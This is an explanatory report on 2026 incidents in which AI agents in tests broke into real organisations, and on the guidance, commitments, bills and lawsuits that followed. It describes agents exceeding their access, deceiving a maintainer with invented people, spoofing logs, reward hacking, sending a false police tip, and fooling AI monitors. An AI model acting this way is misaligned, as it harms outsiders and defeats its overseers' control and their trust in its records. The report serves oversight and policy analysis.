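METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

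Tampering with logs matters because investigators depend on them. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, testers need a copy of the record that agents can't edit. OpenClaw's users also lack such a copy by default.

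METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI for access. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the report's opening, says three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

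### The AI Security Institute's test

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in 10 of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from their sandbox.

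In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

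The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. For example, a member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it only in an isolated environment.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, much faster than OpenAI's response, but the agents had been active for up to three days, and the alarm came from general security monitoring. In Muncaster (2026), *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

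### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

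In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs, obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

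Anthropic identified these cases on 24 July and contacted the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

### A false tip to the police

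On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions*, a post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model filled in the form and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave none.

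Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Any list of prohibitions has this weakness, because its author has to think of every harmful action beforehand. Software that blocked all submissions would have stopped the tip.

The police said the tip was dated 18 July, that their system flagged it as spam and that nobody passed it to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. If an officer had followed up the tip, the delay could have wasted police time and perhaps brought suspicion on an innocent person. The same post described Claude models exploiting flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on data that its owners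 sold.

### Google and Meta

Irregular also ran the test in which Google's Gemini models broke into three companies in May 2026. Kerns writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) that the test was apparently misconfigured and that Gemini reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the intrusions in September, after a newspaper reported them. Sabin notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse.

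Meta's case became public in August. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, lists Meta among the companies whose models left test environments and hacked real organisations. The article links to an NPR report of 8 August that attributes the breach of an outside firm to a sandbox error. Johnson doesn't say what the model reached or when Meta noticed.

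| Case | Internet access | Harm to outsiders | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | None intended; agents got out through Artifactory | Hugging Face lost private data, code and credentials; agents misused accounts elsewhere | 9 days from the first break-in until OpenAI made the connection |
| AISI, July | Given on purpose | Agents deceived and pressured real people; AISI found no resulting harm | Up to 3 days |
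| Anthropic, first three intrusions | Left open by mistake | Data taken and deleted at one company; malicious code on 15 systems; a third company's application breached | Up to about 3 months |
| Anthropic, January | Left open by mistake | Intrusion into third parties' systems | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, false tip | Live websites, as part of the task | A false statement in a homicide case, caught as spam | About 2 months before police heard of it |
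| Google, May | Apparently left open by mistake | Three companies breached; reportedly no information taken | Public after about 4 months |
| Meta | Sandbox error | One outside firm breached | Public on 8 August |

### What went wrong

AISI had allowed the agents internet access because they needed to download tools, but the same connection let them open accounts and send messages to strangers. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI had not told the agents to avoid these actions because it assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, did not need such instructions.

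Anthropic's models got online because of a misconfiguration, and Google's apparently did too. A check before each test could have revealed the open connection. The mistake was worse because the prompts told Claude it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. Anthropic could not inspect Irregular's environment as easily as its own, but it chose to run its models there without their usual filters. To its credit, it says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

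OpenAI's agents had no open connection, so checking for one would not have been enough. They needed software packages, and OpenAI gave them a service that could do much more than deliver packages. Allowlists can have the same weakness when a service they permit can do more than the agents need.

Better monitoring could not have prevented agents from first leaving their sandboxes, but it could have shortened the incidents that followed. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests. An alarm helps only if the person who receives it stops the test, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

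Automatic monitors can also be misled. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because the models produce too much data for people to read. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, some missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. Claude Code's classifier, which is not given the model's reasoning, would have blocked two of the three intrusions that Anthropic tested.

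### The models' own conduct

A person who found a way into another company's systems during a security exercise would be expected to ask before using it. Several models showed signs of recognising the problem but carried on. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but added that it still had a goal to reach. Another agent paused before running unauthorised code, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

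OpenAI attributes this partly to reward hacking during training. Some agents had earned rewards by getting around their environment instead of solving the task, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Difficult tasks made this behaviour worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

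In July, Anthropic called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and described two faults in its models, biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the PyPI run, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. The researchers also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

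Newer models do better on some tests but worse on others. In a simulated repeat of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

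AISI's figures imply that, in its own incident, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are a weak basis for ranking the two models, because some later agents built on what an earlier agent had left behind.

Anthropic believes that its four intrusions would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. A model that reliably stayed within its task would also have prevented them, but no developer can yet promise such a model. Testers can verify a network block before a test begins, so they should rely more on the block than on the model's behavior.

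### What the testers changed

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and locked away the research model. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It prohibits direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, except for a controlled cache for specific tasks. It has also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the June alarm would have had to stop the test.

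AISI will no longer give agents internet access by default, and each evaluation that uses it will need a justification. AISI is also building finer network controls into its simulated networks, which its other tests already had. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, as well as checks to confirm that each task can be solved as intended. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt had led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the task.

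Anthropic's first changes concerned cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to leave the test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced filters must commit to new practices. By default, their sandboxes should have no internet access, and they should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. Prompts should give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than say that the model has no access, which may turn out to be false.

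In October, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". The false tip shows why a rule limited to cybersecurity tests was too narrow. Nobody had asked Haiku to attack anything, and it had internet access because its task was to use ordinary websites. US agencies also issued voluntary guidance on test environments in October.

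### The case for realistic tests

Testers had good reasons for taking some of these risks. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm far more people than any of these incidents did. AISI argues that because a capable human attacker can use the open internet, a test without internet access may miss what a model can do. Anthropic also expects some evaluations to still need internet access, and has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

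This argument supports giving agents access to what an attacker would use, but it doesn't require letting them contact strangers or publish software. AISI's agents could have downloaded tools through an allowlist. Even an allowlist needs care, as the Artifactory incident showed. In May, OpenAI's agents had also used a controlled web cache, intended for reading pages, to create material on Hugging Face.

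Open access can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws, but the agents searched for published answers. A score based on a copied answer is weak evidence of that skill. Real attackers also look things up, but they usually have no published solution to copy.

Testers could instead build a convincing imitation of the internet, but this is expensive. A model that often encounters realistic imitations also has more reason to suspect that the real internet is fake. As simulations become more realistic, testers can rely less on the model to notice when it has left one. Anthropic's research model at first concluded that it was on a full replica of the internet.

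Anthropic lets outside testers use the internet with unreleased models only if both it and the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope. This is a reasonable compromise. Some tests won't meet the condition, so developers will know less about their models, but they can allow for that uncertainty by releasing the models with stricter safeguards. The companies and maintainers that the agents attacked could not choose how to handle their own risk, because nobody had asked them to take part in the tests.

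## Guidance, commitments and bills that followed the test incidents

In the four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, cybersecurity agencies in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia each published voluntary advice on containing AI agents. By early December, six American companies had agreed to deadlines announced by the White House, and members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would give a federal regulator power over advanced models.

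### Three sets of advice for different readers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded first, calling on 4 August for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. The centre published interim advice in a blog post on 20 August and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the centre expects effective practices to change as the technology matures.

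The US advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), followed on 16 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the US advice particularly concerns models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards.

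Australia's advice has the narrowest scope. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre published on 12 November, is for organisations that test AI's cyber capabilities or try AI out for cyber defence. It leaves out production environments, where agents do real work, because the five-country guidance of May already covers them.

| | United Kingdom | United States | Australia |
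|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Designers and operators who build environments for agents | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Senior leaders who authorise and govern cyber tests of AI |
| Does it cover agents in everyday use? | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Main advice on access | Sandbox with access controls | Least privilege, single-use infrastructure, network allowlist | Limited permissions, short-lived credentials |

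The Australian advice would not have applied to the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic was not testing cyber skills at the time. The US practices would have applied only if Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, counts as highly capable and its task counts as long. The UK advice would have applied, because *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes its readers as anyone responsible for building an environment in which agents operate, in organisations of any size.

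### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

The full title of the US document refers to "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation", and the document uses "SI" where others use "AI". An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Agencies have also renamed offices. NSA (2026) announced the practices on behalf of its Super Intelligence Security Center.

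The US definition of a superintelligence (SI) agent covers any AI system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal, so an agent that books a trip would qualify. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, but the definition doesn't require that level of capability.

### Control incidents and near-misses

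NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed.

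An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore treat actions as instructed if they result from a prompt injection or from a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model. By this definition, EchoLeak was not a control incident, because a stranger's email contained the instructions Copilot followed. The deletion of PocketOS's database probably was one, since nobody asked for it and the project's rules prohibited guessing.

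A control incident, in which the agent is the source of the problem, also differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both. An agent could cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

The word "implicit" extends the definition to cases like the false tip, where Anthropic had not forbidden Haiku to submit forms but the lie was plainly outside its task. But the operator has to decide what its implicit limits were and whether a breach was significant, and it may prefer not to find an incident. The agencies recommend setting criteria and severity scores in advance, which makes it harder for the operator to choose a convenient answer afterwards, though they list severity scores among the areas that need more work.

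A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. For example, a tester might find an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed environment before any agent has used it. Recording near-misses may be especially useful because the known incidents could be a small share of the total. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

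### The ten practices

The US agencies divide their practices into five stages, based on existing NIST frameworks for cybersecurity and incident response.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents responsible |
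| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting any agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly |

The first practice covers most of the limits on access. An agent should be able to reach only the information, systems and tools that its intended task requires. Where possible, testers should also build a fresh environment for each run, discard it afterwards, and limit communication between agents to the channels they intended.

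At OpenAI, many agents shared one package service and used it to exchange messages. Giving each run a separate service would have stopped them from communicating that way. But discarding a test environment doesn't remove what an agent has left outside it. In the UK institute's test, an agent created accounts on public websites, and later agents found and reused them. Only a limit on network access could have prevented this.

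The agencies recommend a strict network allowlist where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The gateway then becomes the obvious target, as OpenAI's package service did. The agencies account for this by advising organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company following this advice would treat the agent as an attacker already inside its network and add a second barrier in case the first failed.

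Testers should also identify where an agent could leave something that outlasts the run. The agencies are most concerned that an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model where nobody is monitoring it. If an agent did either, ending the test would no longer be enough to stop it.

The Australian centre adds that credentials should be short-lived and easy to revoke. OpenAI's agents shared a single credential for the package service, so revoking it would have cut off every test that needed packages. If each run had its own credential, staff could cut off one agent without interrupting the others, and would probably be less hesitant to do so.

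### Stopping agents and restarting them

All three governments want people to be able to stop an agent. The UK centre urges organisations to retain the ability to shut agents down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). ASD's ACSC asks testers to try out their emergency shutdown procedures and check that operators can isolate systems. The US agencies want mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and recommend drills.

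They also recommend a written policy that sets a response for each of several defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. A stop button works only if someone chooses to use it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test after the scanning alarm of 27 June but let it continue. If a policy had required ending any run in which an agent scanned outside its own environment, the software would have stopped the test without asking them. However, a false alarm would sometimes end a long and expensive run.

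The seventh practice, on restarting, addresses another of OpenAI's mistakes, which was to resume its tests in July before it had contained the agents. Johnson reports that the US agencies want staff to tell executives about the risks before those executives take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July outage lacked that information.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident and was able to resume most evaluation work about two months later, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had finished the first phase of its security changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A government institute has no product to release, so such a pause harms it less than it would harm a company competing with others.

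### Prompts and built-in safeguards

The Australian centre cautions against relying solely on prompts or on the safeguards built into a model. The UK and US governments in effect take the same position, because each treats instructions as one measure among several. According to ICAEW, the UK advice lists "careful prompting" alongside threat modelling (working out in advance how someone or something could misuse a system), oversight, monitoring and a sandbox with access controls. The US agencies ask testers to state the task's scope and restrictions clearly, but they also recommend technical controls.

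In dangerous-capability tests, this caution is also needed because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so they can hardly rely on them to contain it.

Clear instructions can still prevent some incidents. Written limits also make it easier to decide whether a control incident took place, because the operator has less need to argue about what was implicit.

### When AI monitors AI

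Chris Painter of METR told Congress in October that leaving the monitoring of tests almost entirely to other AI systems had become industry practice. Johnson writes that the US agencies caution against relying on AI alone in this way, but the sentence Johnson quotes is about red-teaming, in which testers attack their own controls to find weaknesses. The agencies want both people and AI systems to do red-teaming, and would use AI only where an agent that went too far could not harm critical systems. Their fourth practice, validating and securing the monitors, does lend some support to Johnson's reading.

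The amount of data makes it hard to use people instead. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for intrusions. If a person needed five minutes for each, reading them all would take about 40 million hours, or the full-time work of 20,000 people for a year. Nobody can require that much review, but people could use their limited time to investigate alarms, read a random sample to find out what the monitor misses, and decide whether a test may restart.

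AI monitors also share weaknesses with the models they watch. Some of Anthropic's monitors missed an attack because they accepted the attacking model's claim that everything was simulated. A network block doesn't depend on judging such claims. Johnson writes that experts who spoke to CyberScoop favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems. Of these, only technical controls work without a person or an AI system first noticing a problem.

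The US agencies also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Critics quoted in the same article say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a small group of little-known nonprofits and research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. A company can hire both. A firm that investigates break-ins would have been useful for tracing what OpenAI's agents did on other companies' servers, but less well placed to explain why 700 agents joined in, which was the question METR studied.

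### What the victims get

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the US practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". However, the eighth practice is for organisations to coordinate with affected parties, and the second is for them to open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. These measures are important for victims. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed that a Claude model had been in its systems. A victim needs to know which credentials the agent took and what it changed, and often only the tester has the full record.

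But these practices are voluntary, so victims can't insist that developers follow them, and they give no one a right to compensation. Anthropic broke no binding rule in the practices when it waited two months to tell the police about a false tip. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion largely with its own tools, at first without knowing whose agents it was dealing with.

One reply is that voluntary advice is quick. The US agencies published theirs three months after the break-in, much sooner than Congress could have passed a law. They can also revise it as methods improve, and they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. The practices may also help a victim in court, as evidence of the standard of care. This works best for future incidents, because developers could not have followed the practices before the agencies published them in October. For the July break-in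 and other earlier incidents, a claimant would have to rely on older sources such as the May guidance.

Another reply is that a company penalised for every incident it reports has a reason to look less hard for incidents. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching its own records, and might have been slower to search if each discovery had brought a fine. This is a fair argument for shielding reports from penalties, especially reports of near-misses. But a law could do that and still require the developer, not the victim, to pay for the damage.

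It is also still unsettled who should give notice when several companies are involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May, before the summer's best-known incidents. Its list of future tasks includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Deadlines were added on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

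Neither deadline by itself limits what an agent can access. The January standards could do so, for example by requiring a sealed network for dangerous tests. Until they exist, the auditors will have no agreed minimum to check against, although they could use the ten practices. The usefulness of the audits will also depend largely on who qualifies as an auditor, given the criticism of METR and Redwood Research, and on whether the auditors can publish what they find.

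The list leaves out some important companies, including Irregular, which supplied the test environments in Anthropic's and Google's incidents. A signatory could require its suppliers by contract to meet the standards, much as Anthropic now requires outside testers to seal their sandboxes.

A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the government but not a law. The White House can embarrass it or take the failure into account when awarding contracts. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might also have a case against a company that advertised its commitments to customers and did not keep them. Such a case would do little for people who were not customers, such as the open-source maintainer whom an agent pressed to accept malicious code.

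Some of the companies say they want more than voluntary commitments. The day before the accord, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to match the rigor of those industries. For an agent, a good safety case would have to state what the agent can reach during training and why the barriers should hold, and an auditor could check those claims against the actual network.

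### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from Transformer, a publication on AI policy. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals target models and their developers, so they would affect an agent's credentials or network connections mostly indirectly.

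| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Possible effect on agents' access | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluations could expose weak containment, but developers would have no federal standard to meet | The new regulator |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator might withhold approval from a model that oversteps its limits | The new regulator |
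| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could see test environments; liability would make weak containment expensive | The new regulator and, for liability, presumably the courts |

Requiring approval before release would have come too late for the incidents of 2026, which happened in tests. OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of the activity at Hugging Face, so the model would not have needed approval. Evaluators inside the company might have seen the warnings in May and June, but they could have stopped the test only if they had the power to do so and could use it quickly enough.

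The liability provision in the SAFE AI Act is the only one of these features meant to help victims directly. It would give a company like Hugging Face someone to claim against and give developers a financial reason to build better sandboxes. It would also settle some disputes about blame. For example, Anthropic would be liable for its model's intrusions even though Irregular supplied the environment. Anthropic says it has already accepted similar responsibility.

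Outside tests, the same rule could be harsh on developers. When an OpenClaw agent harms a stranger, the company that trained the model may be liable, even though it didn't choose the agent's default settings or tools. It could try to recover the money from whoever did, but a volunteer project or a private user may not have it. A fairer rule would base liability on control over the agent's access. A developer would pay in full for harm caused by its own tests and share the cost when others had configured the agent.

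Congress would also have to decide what "unintended" means. If a stranger's prompt injection makes an agent attack a third party, the developer didn't intend the attack, but the US agencies would classify the agent's actions as instructed. A court that used the agencies' definition might excuse the developer, while one that used the ordinary meaning of the word would not.

A statute could set the goal, such as containing an agent during dangerous tests, and let the regulator update the technical requirements, for which the ten practices would be an obvious first draft. Otherwise, companies can object that laws written now will lock in today's techniques, when the agencies themselves expect methods to change.

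Time is a more immediate obstacle, because any bill already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could continue to enforce their own rules before and after a federal law took effect.

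## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of agents during tests. He is suing under California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which was written with AI in mind. The guidance that followed the incidents is voluntary, so it can't force a developer to pay for anything. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

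### The legal claims

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group PBC (the for-profit company) and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, summarises how Bonta applies these laws to OpenAI. The table's last column gives the general legal test.

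| Claim | What OpenAI allegedly did | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Let its agents break into other people's systems | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a shared right |
| Unlawful practice | Created that nuisance | A breach of another law |
| Unfair practice | Developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk | Usually, harm that outweighs the practice's benefits |
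| Fraudulent practice | Misled the public about safety; its agents used impersonation and stolen credentials | That members of the public were likely to be deceived |

The fraud claim is the most straightforward because the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on OpenAI's statements or lost money. It can compare what OpenAI told the public about its sandboxes and monitoring with what its staff knew. But if courts punish only broken promises, developers have a reason to promise less. California's Senate Bill 53 limits this problem by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework.

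The nuisance claim could have wider consequences because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. Bonta's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra*, in which a California appeals court in 2017 upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. Other courts have been wary of extending nuisance law to cover whole industries, and in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioid painkillers.

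The attack on Hugging Face also affected fewer people than lead paint did. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The state therefore points to possible future harm to show a danger to the public at large. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, notes the state's fear that agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks. The court will have to decide how likely such harm must be before a risk counts as a nuisance.

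### Missing safeguards and earlier warnings

Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed or left out safeguards that it builds into its released models, ran the tests in a "flawed and exploitable" environment, and failed to monitor them properly. He also accuses it of breaking its internal policies. In a letter on 4 August, several states had made the narrower complaint that OpenAI never confirmed that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

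Removing the filters is by itself only weak evidence of carelessness, because such tests often require it. But without the filters, the sandbox and the monitoring mattered more, and OpenAI's own account shows that both failed. The clearest failure was that staff let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively. He adds that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. These signs are stronger evidence than the general warnings because they indicated which test staff should investigate.

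Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This is open to challenge, because according to OpenAI's published report, its own investigators connected the attack to the loss of control. In both accounts, OpenAI took days to notice that it had lost control.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The higher figure suggests that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each incident was. Bonta blames OpenAI for this uncertainty. He served a subpoena at the end of September, announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General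 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

Some of Bonta's evidence dates from after the attack. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he cites an OpenAI disclosure from early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure can't show what OpenAI should have foreseen in July, but it supports his argument that the danger continues and a court needs to step in.

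### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta, who disputes this. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated that the company had "disregarded red flags".

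Pusateri is right that the problem is widespread, as the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta show. Four nonprofit organisations have sued all three, along with OpenAI and SpaceX, under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private claimants, so the law requires them to show that they themselves lost money or property.

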